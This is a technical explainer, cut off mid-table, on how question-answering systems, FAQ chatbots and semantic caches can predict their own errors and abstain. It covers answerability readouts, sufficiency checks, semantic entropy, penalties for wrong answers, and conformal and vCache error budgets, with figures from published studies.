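To test this point, a second random forest was trained on the same features and questions to predict whether each question came from SQuAD. The system then answered the questions that looked most like SQuAD. Coverage was 37.9% at 80% accuracy and 14.3% at 90%, well below the coverage achieved using BERT's own probability.

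The detector's mistakes explain part of this poor result, but the goal of detecting unfamiliar questions also limits coverage. BERT was right on 81% of SQuAD questions, so a system with a flawless detector would answer the SQuAD half of the test at 81% accuracy and could add only a few unfamiliar questions, chosen at random, before accuracy fell below 80%. Its coverage would be about 51%, still less than the error predictor's 56%. At 90% accuracy it would do much worse, because knowing that a question comes from SQuAD doesn't help to find the 19% that BERT gets wrong.

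So even if a detector overcame the problems that Li and colleagues describe, predicting errors would be the better aim here, at least for an operator who has the resources to mark answers. The advantage would be smaller for a system that got nearly every unfamiliar question wrong, because a question's source would then predict errors well.

An error predictor does not automatically detect questions that have no answer. When the researchers used theirs to pick out the unanswerable questions in a later version of SQuAD, the system scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a fixed rule that ignored the question. The unanswerable questions closely resembled the answerable ones, and the predictor had not been trained on any.

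Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same division in five recent language models. A classifier that used only the model's confidence in its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, and answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. In a question-matching system, any answer to an uncovered question is wrong, so an error predictor has to detect uncovered questions as well as wrong answers to covered ones. Its training data should include uncovered questions, and the choice of examples matters.

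### Choosing the examples of failure

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this choice in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (October 2026). An answerability readout is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers, taken just before the model starts to answer, to predict whether the passage supplied with the question contains the answer. This is a narrower prediction than whether the model will answer correctly.

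The training data for a readout must include examples whose passages don't contain the answer. The easiest way to make one is to leave the passage blank. Another way is to use a real passage on the same subject, such as a text about the Eastern Bloc with a question about the Western Bloc. The researchers trained readouts both ways with the same questions and labels, and fitted a Platt correction for each on identical examples with real passages. If the blank passages had only put the scores on the wrong scale, this correction would have removed the difference between the two readouts.

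On new SQuAD articles, real passages gave a higher AUROC than blank ones, at 0.947 compared with 0.923 for one language model and 0.934 compared with 0.904 for another. Applying an increasing rescaling to either set of final probabilities can't close this gap. Real passages also gave a better Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.088 compared with 0.106 for the first model and 0.099 compared with 0.121 for the second.

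The effect on the answers themselves was less clear. The researchers used each readout to withhold some of the language model's answers, and scored the result by F1, where a correct abstention also earns credit:

| Which answers the system withheld | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own abstentions | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Those flagged by the readout trained with blank passages | 78.7 | 76.9 |
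| Those flagged by the readout trained with real passages | 82.7 | 78.9 |

With Qwen, the readout trained on blank passages did worse than no readout, and the improvement from the one trained on real passages was within the margin of error. The readouts trained on real passages also let through more answers to unanswerable questions. They scored higher because the increase in correct answers kept was larger. An operator might not accept that trade if errors would do serious harm.

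With a different fitting method or a different layer of the network, blank passages sometimes gave better rankings than real ones. On a second collection, RepLiQA, real passages again gave better rankings, but a classifier given only the question reached an AUROC of 0.982, so this collection is a weak test of whether a readout relates the question to the passage.

For the library, the Saturday question paired with the weekday entry would correspond to a real passage, and a question with no match worth considering would correspond to a blank one. Zhang and colleagues did not test stored questions, but their main result suggests that a predictor trained only on dog questions would be worse at catching Saturday questions, even after calibration.

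They also evaluated the ranking of cases separately from the choice of a threshold. In a set of short invented scenarios, readouts ranked prompts with useful evidence above prompts with an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly within each scenario. But thresholds chosen on the training examples gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of prompt) of only 0.64 and 0.59 for the two models. Choosing the threshold on other scenarios of the kind used in the test raised it to 0.90 and 0.92. An old threshold can therefore fail on new examples even when the ranking is good. Conformal thresholds, which aim to keep errors below a stated limit, have the same problem.

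### When the predictor meets new questions

An error predictor is also trained on data, so it can fail on new kinds of questions, just as the system it checks can. Recent tests show that this happens often, though the severity varies.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report the worst results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They tested five detectors that use a language model's internal representations to find hallucinations, defined as statements that the source text does not support. The detectors were trained on RAGTruth, where they had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80. On SQuAD, without retraining, their AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.55, about the same as guessing.

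Overall scores on RAGTruth were misleading because they pooled question answering, summaries and text written from structured data. The language model hallucinated in 86% of the structured-data cases but only about half of the others, so a rule that flagged every structured-data case and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71 without examining any answers. ReDeEP, a published detector, scored 0.73 on the whole collection but 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the separate tasks. Pooling inflated the overall score, much as it hid the calibration errors in the example of 100 answers. A predictor for an FAQ chatbot could likewise score well just by learning which topics the store covers badly.

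Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, obtained a much better result with a different kind of predictor, a language model trained on a record of the right and wrong answers that eight language models gave to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The predictor reads the question and the answer, so it can use its own knowledge to judge whether the answer is plausible. Its AUROC was 0.896 on TriviaQA, which it had not been trained on, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA.

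Its calibration carried over less well. ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. After the researchers refitted the scale on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, ECE fell to 0.031. Rescaling worked here because the new questions had shifted the scale of the predictor's scores but left their order intact.

However, MMLU and TriviaQA both test general knowledge. *ConfTuner* (2025) tests a larger change by training a language model to state its confidence on mathematics problems and then evaluating it on HotpotQA. ECE was 0.23 and AUROC was 0.66, both worse than the 0.04 and 0.74 obtained after training on HotpotQA. Rescaling could have corrected the ECE but not the AUROC. More varied training data may not be enough either. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing trivia and mathematics questions generally helped a predictor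 on related collections, but gave no consistent benefit on general exam questions.

Simpler predictors sometimes lose less performance on new collections of questions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared two ways to detect unanswerable questions from a language model's internal numbers. One was a trained classifier. The other subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones and scored each new question by how far it lay in the resulting direction. On the collection used for training, the classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions and the simpler method about 83%. On other collections, the classifier's share fell by 30% on average and the simpler method's by 7%. The simpler method was better on three of the four collections, and it improved further when the researchers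 reset its threshold for each one.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a different task, finding names in financial text. Maximum-probability confidence from one model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92 on familiar text, but only about 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. A signal from a second model scored 0.80 on familiar text, 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. An operator who compared the two signals only on familiar text would have chosen the one that did worse on news and tweets.

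A predictor's score can fall on a new dataset because the questions there are harder, even if what it learned still applies. Wagner's classifiers for unanswerable questions had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, the dataset they were trained on, and 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which contains real users' questions, some based on false assumptions. But classifiers trained on CREPE reached only 0.69 to 0.73. SelfAware was much easier, since a classifier that only counted the words in the question scored 0.87 there and 0.59 on CREPE.

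None of these studies tested an error predictor on an FAQ chatbot or a semantic cache. The closest comparison is the classifier that Veselý and colleagues trained on lists of match scores from document search. It did worse on a collection it was not trained on but still outperformed the top match score alone.

The remedies require graded answers to the new questions. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside collection, the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10–0.14 to 0.81, and at the old threshold it was right only 14% of the time. A new threshold raised its accuracy to 87%, but choosing it required labels from that collection. Temperature scaling could not have helped if the threshold had stayed the same. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, so the new threshold may have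 done little more than reverse nearly every verdict.

An operator who can collect examples of the new questions may do better to train the question-answering system on them than to train an error predictor. Kamath and colleagues tested this with questions from the same source as the unfamiliar half of their test. Adding these questions to BERT's training data and using its maximum probability as the confidence score produced a better risk-coverage curve than using them to train the error predictor.

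## Asking a language model whether it can answer

An error predictor has to learn from marked answers, but an operator who has none can show a language model the new question and the retrieved pair, and ask whether the pair answers the question. For the library's Saturday visitor, the instruction might read: "A visitor wants to know when the library closes on Saturdays. The closest stored entry gives 9 p.m. as the closing time on weekdays. Does this entry answer the question?" The language model receives the words "Saturdays" and "weekdays", so it can detect a changed date, name or condition that the match score does not reflect.

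Earlier results suggest that this can work but doesn't always. In Tian and colleagues' test, reading the question and the candidate tables together greatly improved the ranking. The Redis rerankers also read both texts together, but they made the simulated cache perform worse.

### Whether the entry suffices and whether the model knows

An operator can ask a language model for two different judgements. One is whether the retrieved material suffices to answer the question. The other is whether the model knows the answer unaided. Neither implies the other:

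| Question | Closest stored entry | Does the entry suffice? | Does the model know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the library close on Tuesdays? | Weekday closing time | Yes | No |
| When does the library close on Saturdays? | Weekday closing time | No | No |
| What is the tallest mountain in the Alps? | The same question, with the wrong answer "Matterhorn" | Yes | Yes, Mont Blanc |
| What is the capital of Canada? | The capital of Australia | No | Yes, Ottawa |

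*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the first judgement. A context, meaning the text supplied with a question, is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, even if it is false, so the Matterhorn entry passes. A sufficiency check would stop the Saturday error but not the Matterhorn error, which only a model that knows some geography could catch.

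Under this definition, a text is insufficient if it lacks a link needed to reach the answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To test whether a language model can judge if a text is sufficient to answer a question, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts. They made the set difficult by including insufficient texts that were closely related to the question and often named the same person or thing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the labels in 93% of cases when its instructions included one worked example, and in 87% without it. With only 115 cases, the true rate with the example could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. The result is still encouraging because the model needed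 no training for the task and wasn't given the reference answers.

### Questions the retrieved text cannot answer

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what a chatbot does, which is to answer or decline. They collected 2,000 news articles from 2024 and had a language model write questions that sounded relevant to each article but could not be answered from it. For example, one article reported on injuries to American football players, including Justin Jefferson. The model's question was why the Minnesota Vikings had picked him in the 2020 draft, which the article never discussed.

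These questions are closely related to their source articles, which don't answer them. When the researchers used them to search all 2,000 articles, five retrievers ranked the source article first for 46% to 56% of the questions.

Six language models then received about 10,000 of the questions, each with its article. A response counted as a success if it made clear that the article did not contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of successes under three sets of instructions:

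| Model | Answer from the document | The same, with two worked examples | Reason step by step, and state if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

With the plain instruction, even the best model tried to answer 29% of questions that had no answer in the text. Peng and colleagues credit the larger models' gains in the last column to reasoning. But the instruction used for that column also told the models to state explicitly when the document could not answer the question, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Much of the gain may have come from the permission to decline, which an operator can add in one sentence.

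All six models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The table also covers only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. An operator therefore needs to know how often the same instruction makes a model decline questions that the text does answer.

A second experiment used 113 unanswerable and 103 answerable questions that people had checked. The researchers asked several models directly whether each question was out of scope. For three of the smaller models, they also trained a classifier on each model's internal numbers, similar to Zhang, Liu and colleagues' answerability readouts. In all three cases, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model directly. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B roughly matched the direct answers of Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than 20 times its size.

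A model's internal numbers can therefore hold information about answerability that its reply doesn't reflect. But the comparison favoured the classifiers, which had learned from about 15,000 questions made by the same procedure as the test questions. The model was also directly asked only whether the question mentioned people, places or other things absent from the document. This is narrower than asking whether the document answers the question, since a question can be unanswerable even if everything it mentions appears there.

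*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. It relies on direct instructions to a language model at two points. A short first call sorts messages into on-topic and off-topic, to keep sales pitches and job applications out of the search. For on-topic messages, the system retrieves eight passages, and a second call writes the reply, with instructions to state when the passages are insufficient and refer the user to the support team. The first call does not filter out near misses, such as a question about the wrong step of the submission process, because they are still on-topic, so handling them depends on the second call.

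### Stated confidence and P(True)

The simplest way to find out whether a model can answer a question is to ask for a probability along with the answer. This probability is called stated confidence. Joren and colleagues asked for the two most likely answers, each with its probability, and kept the more probable one. The method takes a single call and works with any commercial model, but the model generates the probability as text, and it is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

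Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed a less direct measure, known as P(True). It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, usually several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. A new instruction shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false.
3. The operator reads off the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word.

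If a provider hides these probabilities, the operator can repeat step 2 and use the share of "true" verdicts as P(True), so four out of five gives 0.80. The idea behind the method is that checking a proposed answer may be easier than producing one, as it often is for people.

Language models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated in 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, reports that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on it, and none got even 30% of the answers right. Very hard questions exaggerate the problem, because a model that is usually wrong can only be well calibrated by stating very low confidence almost every time. The paper also notes that calibration doesn't measure abstention. A model that answered every question wrongly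 with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error, but a user who ignored the confidence figure would still get only wrong answers.

Most users never ask for a probability, so they can only judge an answer by its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording helps them do this. They wrote a second version of 142 factual questions, leaving out the main subject of each. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Library visitors also leave out such details, as in "How do I renew?", which could refer to a loan or a card.

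Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. When they attempted an answer, they were wrong 39% of the time on complete questions and 52% of the time on incomplete ones. Across both types of question, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" and the low reasoning settings may have discouraged hedging, but many chatbots run with similar instructions, and their users see the same kind of text.

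### Combining the two judgements

Joren and colleagues found that abstaining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would discard many right answers, because the models they tested were right in 35% to 62% of those cases. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training, or the text supplied a missing piece of it. Sometimes the question allowed only yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right.

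The researchers trained a simple formula to predict errors from the model's confidence and a yes-or-no label for sufficiency. On HotpotQA, using the formula instead of confidence alone raised Gemma 27B's share of right answers by more than ten points when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was more than five points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18% of all questions right, adding the label brought no improvement.

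Confidence and the sufficiency label are both useful because neither is enough alone. Wagner found that, in five recent models, confidence predicts whether an answer is right much better than it predicts whether the question has an answer. The sufficiency label should matter more in a library than in these tests, since models have probably not memorised details such as the closing times of most help desks. Confidence should matter more for general-knowledge questions.

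### Semantic entropy

A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such errors as confabulations, arbitrary answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them and that often contradict each other when the question is repeated.

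Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, turned this instability into a warning signal. The operator samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. "At 9 p.m." and "The doors close at nine in the evening" therefore form one group, though they share hardly any words. In the simplest version, the share of answers in group $c$ is $p_c$, and the semantic entropy is

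$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. The system abstains when the result is too high.

Suppose a language model answers the library's visitors with the closest stored entry in front of it, and the operator samples ten answers to each question:

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Result |
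|---|---|---|---|
| When does the library close on Tuesdays? | 9 p.m. (10) | 0 | Right |
| Can I bring my dog? | Yes (4), no (3), assistance dogs only (3) | 1.09 | Guesswork |
| When does the library close on Saturdays? | 9 p.m. (10) | 0 | Wrong |

The semantic entropy for the dog question is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop that answer. The Saturday answer passes with the same entropy as the Tuesday one, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers and the model makes the same mistake every time. A bad match could make this worse, since all ten answers draw on the same misleading entry.

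How common repeated errors are in recent models can be estimated from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which tested a simple relative of semantic entropy. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from a collection called SimpleQA. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores and may be off by a point:

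| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model already declined more often than the others when it had a single answer to give, so perhaps the errors that remained were the ones it repeated. Every model also lost right answers, from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13 for Grok 4. More samples would catch more of the errors that vary between samples, but not those the model repeats every time.

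### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives the best expected score however small $p$ is. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, which favours models that guess. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when it finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know".

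The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and tell the model the price. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. At 90% it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and the model should answer. The two options are equal at 75%. In general, to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

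An operator can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold if the model's confidence is well calibrated. If a model's confidence is 80% but it is right only 60% of the time, an operator who relies on that confidence would expect to gain 0.2 points per answer but would lose 0.6 on average.

The argument explains why a developer would be tempted to build a model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scores. Some models abstain often despite the effect on their scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* reports SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6% of the answers right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers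 told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

### Tests that separate errors from refusals

Researchers can also test a model's confidence without asking for a number, by telling it how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. The researchers tried this with the four larger models, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they gave a single answer, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. Adding the two-answer check improved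 every model's score at every penalty.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across several fields, calculates its main score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Only three leading models scored above zero when the test appeared. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Of every 100 questions, Grok 4 therefore got about 39 wrong and left 22 unanswered, while GPT-5 got about 49 wrong and left 12 unanswered.

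For models from 2026, a table on the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, newer models still differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. The table gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so it would answer about 37 questions in 100 wrongly, compared with 49 for GPT-5. It gets more questions right than GPT-5 but is no more likely to decline the ones it can't answer. The hallucination rate matters more than accuracy for an operator whose users mostly ask unfamiliar questions.

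These tests measure only the second of the two judgements, which is how the model responds when its own knowledge is not enough to answer. None of them gives the model a retrieved entry that almost fits the question.

### Overconfidence after a failed search

Retrieved text can make a model less willing to abstain, even when the text doesn't help. Joren and colleagues compared how often three models from 2024 declined to answer with and without retrieved documents:

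| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Models abstained less often when they were given retrieved documents. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. The researchers suggest that any text on the subject raises a model's confidence. Models they trained on examples in which the right reply was "I don't know" still gave more wrong answers than refusals.

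This is a reason for operators to use a separate call to ask whether the entry is enough to answer the question, before the model writes anything for the user. The separate call lets the model judge the entry before it has an answer to justify, whereas a model that must produce an answer may use whatever text it is given. The 93% result came from a separate call of this kind, but none of these studies compared the two arrangements on the same questions, and the finding about retrieved documents may not hold for current models.

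### What the extra calls cost

A question-matching system without a language model pays almost nothing per question, so any of these methods is a large relative increase. They differ widely:

| Method | Language-model calls per question |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | 1 |
| Stated confidence | 1, which also produces the answer |
| Two answers and a consistency check | 3 |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 10, plus the comparisons of meaning |
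| P(True), as Joren and colleagues ran it | At least 25 |

The *Nature* experiment gives a rough idea of the price. It cost $2,779 for four models, 4,326 questions and five sets of scoring rules, or about three cents for each question with two answers and a check. It used expensive models that reason at length before they answer, whereas a sufficiency check can use a much smaller model and needs only a one-word reply.

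In a semantic cache, the check also eats into the saving that justifies the cache. Suppose a fresh answer costs one cent and a check costs a tenth of a cent. Of 1,000 questions, 400 pass the similarity threshold, and 100 of those are false matches:

| Arrangement | Cost | False matches delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | $10.00 | 0 |
| Cache without a check | $6.00 | 100 |
| Cache with a check that is right 93% of the time | $7.54 | 7 |

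In the last row, the check costs 40 cents. It passes seven false matches and rejects 21 good ones, so the model has to write 714 fresh answers. The operator gives up $1.54 of a $4.00 saving to avoid 93 wrong answers, a trade most operators would accept. But if a check cost as much as a fresh answer, the total would exceed $11, and the operator would do better to switch the cache off.

Checking only the borderline matches, say those that score between 0.80 and 0.90, and trusting the rest would reduce the number of calls to the model, but it can miss errors. In the library, it would check the Tuesday question's correct match, at 0.88, but miss the wrong match for the Saturday question because that scored 0.93.

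## Whether an error limit holds when the questions change

An operator who can't check every match may still want a limit on wrong answers. Researchers who study semantic caches call this limit the error budget, $\delta$, and usually define it as the largest share of all questions that may receive a wrong reused answer. With an error budget of 1%, a cache that handles 10,000 questions may return up to 100 wrong reused answers.

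One view is that the operator can test the cache on labelled questions in advance and choose a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep errors within the limit on future questions. The other is that the cache has to keep measuring its errors in use and become stricter when they rise. The first approach takes less work because nobody has to check anything after launch, but its guarantee assumes that future questions resemble past ones. vCache falls between the two, since it learns while in use but its guarantee also assumes that the questions don't change.

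### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold is one that the operator calculates from labelled questions so that the error rate on new questions stays within a stated limit. Suppose the library has $n$ past questions and knows for each whether the nearest stored answer was right. Let $k(\tau)$ be the number that would have received a false match at threshold $\tau$. The version of the method that suits an error budget picks the lowest threshold for which

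$$\frac{k(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \delta$$

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as an error, which is the worst case. With 999 past questions and an error limit of 1%, the threshold may let through nine false matches. With 99 questions, it may let through none. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the condition, so the system has to abstain every time.

This works when the 999 past questions and the next one are equally likely to have come in any order. The library's threshold is never lower than the lowest threshold that lets through at most ten false matches among all 1,000 questions. It can therefore let through a false match on the next question only if that question is among those false matches, and the chance of this is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

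The argument assumes only that every order is equally likely, which is called exchangeability. The limit holds even if the embedding model is poor and the scores are badly calibrated, though a poor model will make the system abstain more often. But the limit applies to the average over all questions, so the error rate can be much higher on one topic than on another.

Exchangeability fails if visitors start asking different things. If the library chose its threshold in October and exam season brings many questions about Saturday opening, the October questions are no longer a fair sample of what visitors ask. Exchangeability can also fail when only the store changes, because a new entry can produce false matches for questions that previously had none. Schroeder and colleagues replayed 150,000 search queries through a cache with a fixed threshold of 0.99, and the error rate reached 1.7% by the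 end and was still rising.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested a conformal threshold for a semantic cache on 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, so the kind of prompt changed during the test. The cache sent the first 10% of the prompts to the language model to collect labels, then chose a threshold and kept it fixed. The error limit was 1%, but the error rate ended between 11.4% and 12.5% over five runs. The cache reused an answer for about 62% of the prompts, and nearly one in five of those answers was wrong.

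The same method stayed within budget in all 12 other combinations of question stream and budget in the test, which suggests that the change in the prompts caused the failure. However, sorting by class is an extreme change that would rarely occur in a real cache.

### How vCache decides

vCache keeps a record for each stored entry. When a new question's nearest match is that entry and the cache calls the language model anyway, it compares the fresh answer with the stored one. It then records the match score $s$ and whether the two answers agreed. From these records it fits a logistic curve for the chance that the stored answer is right:

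$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s - t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the score at which the chance is 50%, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Each entry has its own $t$ and $\gamma$.

The cache then uses $p$ to set how often it calls the model instead of reusing the answer. Let $\tau$ now stand for the probability of a call. A fresh answer counts as right by definition, so an error occurs only if the cache reuses the answer, with probability $1 - \tau$, and the answer is wrong, with probability $1 - p$. To stay within the budget, the cache needs

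$$(1 - \tau)(1 - p) \le \delta, \quad \text{or} \quad \tau \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{1 - p}$$

Take a budget of 1% and a stored answer with an estimated 95% chance of being right. Then $\tau$ is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8, so the cache calls the model 80% of the time and reuses the answer 20% of the time. The error rate is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, exactly the budget. Other estimates give the following results:

| Estimated chance that the stored answer is right | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
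|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the cache calls the model | 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong answers, if the estimate is exact | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A random draw settles each case, so two people who ask the same question may get a stored answer and a fresh one.

An estimate based on a handful of records could be far too high, so vCache replaces $p$ with a more cautious figure. It picks a value $t'$ above the fitted $t$, far enough that the true value exceeds $t'$ with a chance of at most $\varepsilon$. The cautious estimate is

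$$\alpha = (1 - \varepsilon) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s - t')}}$$

A small $\varepsilon$ makes the first factor larger but raises $t'$, which makes the second factor smaller. vCache tries a range of values and keeps the one that allows the most reuse. If an entry has no records, the cache always calls the model.

On 45,000 classification prompts, Schroeder and colleagues found that the correct matches in the records had an average score of 0.84 and the incorrect ones 0.85. The best threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.0 across individual entries. The records cover only the prompts for which the cache called the model, so they omit the matches it reused with confidence. The scores of correct and incorrect matches probably overlap less when all matches are included.

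Even with a separate curve for each entry, the cache can't accept the library's Tuesday question and reject the Saturday one, because each curve can only rise with the score. But if visitors often ask both questions, the entry's records will conflict, the estimate will stay low, and the cache will send most questions of either kind to the model. The library would lose savings on that entry but avoid most of the errors.

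### What vCache's guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that questions arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, and that the logistic curve has the right shape for every entry. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not hold otherwise. To support the choice of curve, they plotted the two entries with the most records in one test (42 and 33 records) and all the entries combined. The plots had the expected S shape, but the other entries had too few records for a close check.

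Suppose visitors asked the library only about weekdays for months. The records for the weekday entry would show almost no errors, and at high scores the cautious estimate could pass 99%. With a 1% error budget, vCache would then stop calling the model for those scores. When exam season began, it would give the weekday closing time to visitors who asked about Saturday. It would not record these errors, because it adds to the records only when it calls the model.

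vCache did well in its developers' tests. On the classification prompts, with budgets of 1%, 2% and 3%, its error rates were 0.4%, 1.2% and 1.4%. Cui and colleagues also found it fairly robust. It stayed within budget in 14 of their 15 combinations of stream and budget. The exception was the sorted stream with a budget of 2%, where the error rate averaged about 2.3% and reached 2.9% in the worst run. vCache therefore exceeded its budget when the questions changed, but by far less than the conformal threshold did.

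### The unused part of the budget

Cui and colleagues report that vCache used only 12% to 55% of its error budget on three shuffled streams. An operator willing to accept more errors was therefore paying for calls that the cache could have avoided.

One cause is that vCache learns about each entry only from that entry's own records. In these tests it never reused an entry's answer before the entry had four records, and for 33% to 64% of questions the nearest entry had fewer. Another cause is that vCache applies the 1% error budget to each question separately, so what a very low-risk question leaves unused can't go to a riskier one.

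Suppose a cache has a budget of 1% for 1,000 questions, or ten errors, and knows the chance that each stored answer is right:

| Questions | Chance that the stored answer is right | Reused under vCache's rule | Wrong | Reused with a shared budget | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.8% | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
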